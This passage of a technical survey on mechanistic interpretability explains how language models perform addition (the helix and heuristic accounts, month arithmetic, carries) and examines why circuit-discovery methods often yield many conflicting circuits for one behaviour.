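A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had examined GPT-J, the same Pythia model and two sizes of Llama 3 in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, and concluded that these models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. They looked at individual neurons, and included subtraction, multiplication and division as well as addition.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a circuit with a few attention heads and most of the MLP blocks had a faithfulness of 0.96 when everything else was fixed at its mean. In the middle and late MLP blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Many of these neurons responded to a recognisable pattern. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of the numbers in that range.

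An automatic procedure then compared each neuron's activity with a list of simple rules, such as "the first number is even", and accepted a match if the overlap was above 60%. It matched 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation with at least one rule. Nikankin and colleagues call such a neuron a heuristic. With made-up neurons of this sort, 36 + 59 might work as follows:

| The neuron is active because | 85 | 94 | 95 | 96 |
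|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sum is between 90 and 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the sum ends in 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the sum is odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the numbers are in the 30s and the 50s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total added to the logit | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

No neuron picks out 95, but it gets the highest total.

To check that the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. They then removed neurons for the rules that apply to a given prompt, which lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that don't apply. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer for the applicable rules brought accuracy close to zero, both in the finished model and at every earlier stage of training they tested.

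Nikankin and colleagues also tried to explain the models' errors. The sums that a model got wrong had more applicable heuristics on average than the ones it got right, so a shortage of heuristics doesn't explain the errors. The heuristics added slightly less to the logit of the right answer when the model was wrong, but this is a rather weak explanation. The heuristics were also identified by looking at plots, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have imposed their own categories on the neurons.

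### Whether the accounts conflict

The helix and heuristics accounts disagree largely because they describe different parts of the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the vectors that pass between MLP blocks, while Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons that read and write those vectors. Both papers cover GPT-J and the same Pythia model, so the disagreement can't come from studying different models.

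One neuron can fit both descriptions. Suppose its input is cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10), a wave with period 10. The input is 1 when the sum ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and lower otherwise. If the neuron activates only when its input is above 0.9, it is a heuristic for "the sum ends in 5". A longer wave combined with the line would similarly give a heuristic for a range of sums. Claude's features look much the same, with last-digit features in place of the short periods and rough-size features in place of the long one. However, Lindsey and colleagues used a different model and a transcoder.

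The two papers still disagree about how orderly the mechanism is. If a few waves explain the neurons, one can predict what most neurons do from the waves' periods, whereas a collection of rules would require a separate explanation for each neuron. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves for addition but consider them only part of the mechanism.

Experiments with months and weekdays give some support to the more orderly view. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February, rather than moving six places around a circle, even though it represents the months on one.

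They used distributed alignment search to find the month, the offset and the answer in the model's activations. Both inputs could be swapped with over 95% interchange-intervention accuracy just before the MLP block in layer 18. Just after it, accuracy for the month dropped by about 80 points, while the answer became available. They then moved activations between tasks:

- From "6+8=" into a question about months: the model tended to answer February. For months this worked about as often as the model normally gets such questions right, and for weekdays and hours at least 40% of the time.
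- From "six months after August" into an ordinary sum: the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month. One of these two numbers was the top answer in over 60% of cases.

The second result is hard to get from a circle of 12 months, because 14 and 2 are the same point on it. The result also explains some errors. The model often got questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but in 63% of the swaps from these questions it produced the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month, here June.

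Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP block in layer 18. The neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period. So they are narrow, as Nikankin and colleagues describe, but arranged by the periods that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. These waves may be only part of how the model adds, because the researchers had to make them ten times stronger than normal to steer its answers reliably.

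*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorted earlier studies into an "algorithmic" camp and a "heuristic" camp, but later writers tend to combine the two. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats the helix and heuristics papers as evidence for the same method, in which the model represents each number on several circles at once. It objects to the phrase "the addition circuit" because the singular suggests one self-contained mechanism, when there are several parallel computations, each ambiguous without the others. On this view, the bag of heuristics is also an algorithm, in which the model works out several partial facts about the sum and then chooses the number that fits them best.

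### The missing carry

None of these accounts includes a carried 1, which *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) considers a serious gap. It argues that no study of ordinary language models has found a representation that lets researchers change a digit and have the carry update correctly while the rest of the sum stays intact. It adds that most studies don't consider sums with carries. Since carrying is essential to addition, the circuits found so far may be incidental to how the models add.

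Carrying is essential to column addition, but not to every way of adding. A model that combines a rough size with a last digit has no carry to update, which would fit the earlier failure to find one in Llama 3.1 using rotations. The objection still applies in a weaker form, because an account of addition should predict what the model will answer when someone changes a digit, including when the change creates or removes a carry. The answer 98 for 36 + 59 shows how far the two-route account is from doing that.

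Some models do store information about carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied language models that add several numbers and write the answer from left to right. The activations clustered by the digit the model was about to write, and each cluster was layered by how much, if anything, the column to the right carried over. These layers show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it the way column addition does.

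Training also affects which method a model learns. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that a small transformer trained on multiplication learned an explicit representation of the incoming carry when its training examples had a space before each digit of the answer. The model stored the carry at these spaces. According to the paper, this is consistent with large models using heuristics, because their training data never required systematic carrying. How a model splits up numbers could matter too. The models in the helix and heuristics papers treat a number like 36 as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues note that a model with one token per digit might learn something closer to the schoolbook method.

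### Is there always a shorter description?

An algorithm is most useful when it is much shorter than a list of what each part computes. For some behaviours, no short algorithm can exist. There are 2^k possible lists of k yes-or-no answers but only 2^k − 1 strings of fewer than k bits, so at least one list has no shorter description. Naming the capitals of countries is a little like this, since knowing one country's capital doesn't help us work out another's.

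A model can add numbers without using the simple rule for the last digit of a sum, "add the last digits and drop the tens". Claude appears to store the result for 6 and 9 as a separate fact, much as people do. If so, the rule correctly describes the result of this step, but the model finds that result in a table with up to 100 entries.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models generally end up with a mix of mechanisms for each task. One example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. The rules of Othello are short, but the model seems to work out legal moves with many narrow rules, including one that updates particular squares only when a player has moved to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Listing such rules may be the only accurate way to describe some of the model's steps.

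A description also has to be longer if it must cover the model's mistakes. GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, and we can't predict which ones from an algorithm that always adds correctly. To predict the wrong answers, we would probably need to know how strongly each neuron responds to each sum, which would make the description nearly as long as the list of parts.

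## Many circuits for one behaviour

Experiments support both the helix and the bag of heuristics as accounts of how the same models add. Finding out how many accounts would pass the field's tests would require trying every subgraph and every algorithm, which is impossible in a language model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks with four to ten hidden units. These are plain MLPs with no attention, so the results may not carry over to transformers.

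### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, so it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They counted explanations in two ways:

- Circuit first: they ran every subnetwork alone, with all other units and connections removed, and called it perfect if it got every test input right. They then listed the logic gates, such as AND or OR, that each of its units could stand for.
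- Algorithm first: they took a formula for XOR and looked for groups of units that could stand for its intermediate gates. They accepted a mapping only if its interchange-intervention accuracy was 100%.

The first count gave 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 readings in total. The second covered only two of the 56 formulas that the method could generate and gave 159 perfect mappings, including some for each formula. Two explanations counted as different if they named different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

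A made-up network shows how one circuit can have more than one reading:

```
h1 = x1 + x2
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
y  = 3·h1 − 4·h2          the answer is 1 if y is above 0.5
```

| Inputs | h1 | h2 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 or 1 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

h1 is an OR gate if we count it as "on" from 1 upwards, and an AND gate if we count it as "on" only at 2. We have the same choice for h2. XOR is "OR but not AND", so h1 could be the OR gate and h2 the AND gate, or the other way round, and both readings fit every row.

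An interchange intervention rules out the second reading. With 0 1 as the base, we give h1 the value it has on 1 1. If h1 were the AND gate, this would switch it on and change the answer to 0. But y is now 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4, so the answer is still 1. The first reading passes every such test. Interventions therefore rule out some explanations, but in the real network 159 mappings passed, even without the very flexible mappings that make causal abstraction trivial.

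The disagreement is probably smaller than the totals suggest, because the totals can include the same circuit with useless units added. The number of readings also grows exponentially with a circuit's size, so a few large circuits could account for most of the 45,500. Still, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest explanation didn't single one out either. They also question why one extra node should rule out a different explanation.

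They repeated the counts on other networks, widening the hidden layers from two units to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. The medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

Training a network to compute several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear change beyond that. A language model does far more tasks with the same parts, but it is also far larger, and the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

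Another test used a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits, each of which can be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers. The earlier layers as a whole count as one valid circuit, so the full network has at least 3,209.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it is a problem to have conflicting explanations of one behaviour. People seem to need a single coherent explanation to feel they understand something, and these explanations disagree about what happens inside the network. But an explanation may only need to help us predict or control behaviour. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but predict the same results. The comparison is imperfect because "h1 is the OR gate" and "h1 is the AND gate" predict different results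 when someone changes h1.

### How a search settles on one circuit

In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) counts roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, treating each head's query, key and value inputs as separate. No one can test every subset of these edges, so automated methods take shortcuts.

ACDC starts with the whole graph and the same kind of prompt pair as activation patching, one normal and one corrupted. For each edge in turn, it replaces what the edge carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. It removes the edge if

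(KL divergence without the edge) − (KL divergence with it) < τ

and goes on to the next edge with all earlier removals still in place. A higher threshold τ gives a smaller but less faithful circuit.

Attribution-based methods estimate every edge's effect from a few runs, while the rest of the model is intact:

estimated effect ≈ (corrupted value − normal value) · (gradient of the score at that edge)

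They then keep the edges with the largest estimates.

Both shortcuts have trouble with redundancy. Suppose edges P and Q carry the same information, so that removing either one alone raises the KL divergence by 0.01, but removing both raises it by 2. With τ at 0.1, ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first and then keeps the other. An attribution method may give both edges low scores and remove them both. Either way, the resulting circuit doesn't show that there were two routes.

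Even a single search method can return very different circuits for the same behaviour. Khadka trained a program to prune edges on 12 tasks and then applied it to new ones. For simple syllogisms, it kept 1,175 edges. After a little more training on that task, it kept 290, and faithfulness rose from 0.83 to 0.92.

### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether differences like these reflect different computations. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the target, which is the copying that induction heads do.

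In four of the conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band. Each band had 703 lowercase words, matched for length. A fifth condition, the control, drew on all four bands in proportion to how common the words are. ACDC produced 75 circuits, one for each combination of the five conditions, three samples of prompts per condition, and five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

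Circuits from different bands shared slightly fewer edges than circuits from different samples of the same band. To see whether this mattered, the researchers took the edges that appeared in all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They added the further edges found for one band and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on the same band | Gain on other conditions |
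|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12 points | 10 points |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30 points | 28 points |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45 points | 43 points |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51 points | 49 points |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 76 points | 73 points |

(Overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit.)

Between 81% and 97% of the gain from the added edges carried over from rare words to common ones. Much less should have carried over if the edges did something special for rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". On the same band, the added edges close the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, so they seem to include everything in that band's circuit outside the core, and the test in effect shows whether whole circuits transfer.

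By itself, the universal core reached 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The heads with the usual induction pattern were concentrated in the core, which contained all 25 of them in the largest model. About 90% of the edges found in only one band appeared in only one of the three samples, which suggests that the search picked them more or less by chance.

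In the largest model, circuits transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than the other way round. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. That is plausible, but the difference still means the circuits are less interchangeable than the averages suggest.

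They also swapped activations between prompts from different bands at the position where the model predicts the next word. The model then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, as often as with two prompts from the same band. However, the swap worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer. This result shows that the models store answers in the same form for rare and common words, but reveals less about how they find them.

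### A control with two different rules

To check that the test could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with a known one. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. After the first cue, the model had to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. After the second, it had to ignore the text and answer from a table it had memorised.

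Seven models learned both rules. In six, knocking out the attention heads after the first layer damaged the copying but not the table, while knocking out the later MLP blocks damaged the table but not the copying. The researchers then ran their usual procedure on these six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

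The procedure can therefore detect two clearly separate algorithms, but it might miss two that share most of their parts, such as the clock and pizza algorithms. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt, so it could overlook that the model uses the same edge at different positions for rare and common words.

The result held fairly well on subject-verb agreement, where edges from one band helped other bands almost as much as their own edges did. The researchers ran fewer tests on this task, and one model showed a small but significant advantage on the band its circuit came from. They tested both tasks only on Pythia models. Changing the ablation weakened the evidence on copying. Zero ablation left the circuits in the three larger models near chance. With mean ablation, only 66% of the gain carried over in the largest model, though the difference from the band's own gain was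 not statistically significant.

### Keeping a node or keeping an edge

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that circuits looked much better when they evaluated them less strictly. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components, and the search selects only one of those edges. An edge-level evaluation keeps that edge and corrupts the other 49, while the less strict source-level evaluation keeps all 50 because the head is part of the circuit.

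For the universal core of the largest model, switching from edge-level to source-level evaluation raised accuracy from about 12% to about 97%. The smallest gain in any model was 22 percentage points. The source-level evaluation restored most of the connections that the core was missing, so the high score came from a much larger circuit than the one the search had selected.

They recommend reporting the edge-level score and treating the source-level score as an upper bound, though it won't always be one, because some connections lower the score. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) and most other recent work on automatic search also use edges, but Miller and colleagues had found that ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit.

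The number of circuits found also depends on the size of the parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Circuits of whole components contained much the same components on every example of a task, but circuits for unrelated tasks also shared largely the same MLP blocks. Circuits of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples of it. Counting neurons therefore gives many circuits for one behaviour, while counting components may give a single circuit that many behaviours share.

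### Looking for alternatives on purpose

In the copying study, changing the prompts produced different circuits. Chen and colleagues instead searched for different circuits by penalising overlap with the edges of earlier ones. They used gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, and required each circuit to work with all edges outside it set to zero.

Researchers found two circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, one with 1,158 edges and one with 1,289, that both gave the right name every time. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in the two combined. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The researchers went on to find 20 such circuits, and the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more.

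Chen and colleagues argue that the model has several complete mechanisms in normal operation, unlike the backup heads, which matter mainly after damage. Their figures give some reason to doubt this. With A removed, the rest of the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, although it still contained 1,193 of B's edges. So either the 96 shared edges are essential, or B works only when the parts around it are inactive. In the second case, the model may not use B in normal operation, even though B can be isolated from it.

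Another of their circuits has only three edges. In Wang and colleagues' account, the shortest route from the repeated name to the logits passes through three heads, which takes four edges. If that account is right about the full model, the three-edge circuit must reach the answer some other way. The search still found good circuits after the researchers banned any one of these three edges, so none of them was essential.

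### Circuits that fail on different prompts

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) started by asking whether two competent analysts who used circuit discovery on the same model would file the same account of it.

Mahale ran attribution-based searches for circuits in GPT-2 small that perform the indirect-object task. The runs combined different choices, taken from published work, of search objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, score, size threshold, wording and random sample. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour came from and how many parts were involved.

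Two randomly chosen analyses gave different descriptions of the behaviour 73% of the time. The most common description, based on 41% of the circuits, was that many parts of the early layers produce the behaviour. The second most common, based on 28%, was that a few parts of the late layers produce it. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

This overlap is about the same as between Chen and colleagues' two circuits, but here the circuits did not work equally well. Mahale compared which prompts each circuit got right and found that two circuits agreed on 60.3% of them. To allow for chance, Mahale used Cohen's kappa:

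kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average was 0.015, which means chance alone would have given about 59.7% agreement. Mahale takes this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues, because circuits that carried out the same computation should be interchangeable.

Much of the difference between the two studies seems to come from which circuits they compared, since circuits that can't do the task are bound to differ. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and about a third of them had only 10. Accuracy was 51% at the lower end, which is chance if the test compares the two names, and 95% at the upper end.

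These weak circuits probably passed selection because of the scores used. More than half of the surviving circuits were selected using comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much a model's performance drops when the circuit is removed. A circuit of ten edges might score well on this without being able to do the task by itself. Attribution-based search may also have contributed. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used it to find circuits as small as those from ACDC, the attribution-based circuits got at most 15% of prompts right in the four larger models.

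The two studies also use different measures. Even the accurate circuits in Mahale's study had a kappa below 0.05, because they made their few mistakes on different prompts. The Pythia circuits might do no better. If two circuits are each right on a share a of prompts, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on

a² + (1 − a)²

of them. The Pythia circuits' average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96% in the four larger models, which gives 79% to 92%. Bayat Makou and colleagues observed agreement of 78% to 93%. This is only a rough comparison of averages, but it suggests that circuits can transfer well and still have a kappa near zero.

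Bayat Makou and colleagues also have a baseline. Pairs of circuits from different bands agreed slightly more often than pairs from the same band, so word frequency didn't cause the disagreements. Unrelated mistakes don't show that two circuits use different algorithms, since noise from the replaced activations could also produce them.

Some of the instability Mahale found also disappears when the circuits are more alike. Among circuits of equal size, two statements about the layers alone differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. That is still too much disagreement for an official filing, which is the use Mahale was considering. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale has planned a replication on a Pythia model but has not yet reported it.

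### Neuron groups and uncertain answers

Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from a large Qwen3 model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) then asked how many neurons such a change requires. The study used smaller models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families and two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?"

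For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they have when the model is given only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example) on 28 of the 32 questions across the three models. Doing the same with random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Depending on the question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons.

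In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model's initial preference for the right answer was weaker. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the difference in logits was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was 4 or more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and calls the finding exploratory.

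Arithmetic could explain much of this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the difference in logits by 1. If the difference starts at 2.5, any three neurons change the answer, and we can easily pick two sets of three that don't overlap. If it starts at 7.5, we need eight neurons, and any two sets of eight chosen from 12 must overlap. The real neurons' effects were roughly additive, so the alternatives could be different parts of one mechanism rather than separate mechanisms, with each part large enough to change an uncertain answer.

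Yavuz's test is also weaker than the test for a circuit, because a neuron group only has to change the answer when altered, while a circuit has to produce the answer with everything else ablated. Giving the neurons values from an unrelated question removed most of the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect is just disruption.

Setting a group of neurons to zero can give a misleading picture of what they do. In a separate experiment, zeroing 12 neurons in a small Qwen3 model lowered its preference for the right capital city by 27%, and the effect also appeared on new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Like component B in the first made-up model, they supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, with no sign that it concerned any particular city.

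### What to do about it

One remedy is to repeat the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the edges found in most runs. In their study this raised accuracy by about five percentage points, but their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours. The method can also fail when parts are interchangeable. If three edges do the same job and each run keeps a different one, none appears in most runs, and the combined circuit may not work even though the circuit from each run did. The universal core of the largest Pythia model may have lost most of its accuracy this way, because it kept only the edges found under every condition. Repeating a search also won't find routes that it consistently misses, which is why Chen and colleagues had to penalise overlap.

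Transfer tests are better at separating a difference in edges from a difference in function. Rai and colleagues found that circuits for variants of the indirect-object task often failed to transfer. The test is most useful when every circuit does its own task well and there is a baseline from repeated runs on the same kind of prompt. Otherwise, a failure caused by a poor circuit or ordinary noise can look like evidence of a second mechanism. Even a successful transfer doesn't identify the algorithm, since two algorithms can be equally accurate on both sets of prompts.

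Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter causal criteria would help. Causal abstraction, as they describe it, requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving any part out. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion has a similar effect. When either of two circuits can do the task, the criterion combines the two rival explanations into one with two routes, which is more accurate but harder to read and test. For circuits like Chen and colleagues', one could also check whether each part does the same thing inside the circuit as in the full model, which would rule out circuits that work only when the rest of the model is disabled.

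The remaining option is to accept several explanations, as long as they agree on what they will be used for. Mahale turns this into a rule for official filings. Analysts list the defensible ways to do the analysis, run them all, and file a claim only if a large enough share of the results supports it. No version of the claim met even the most lenient threshold considered, 80%. The most general version, which allowed only two possible statements, reached 73%.

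Whether several circuits are good enough depends on how they will be used. All the Pythia circuits contain the heads that carry out the copying rule, so any of them would be enough to predict that the model will repeat a sequence, but none would reliably show which single edge to cut to stop the repetition, because another run might have replaced that edge.
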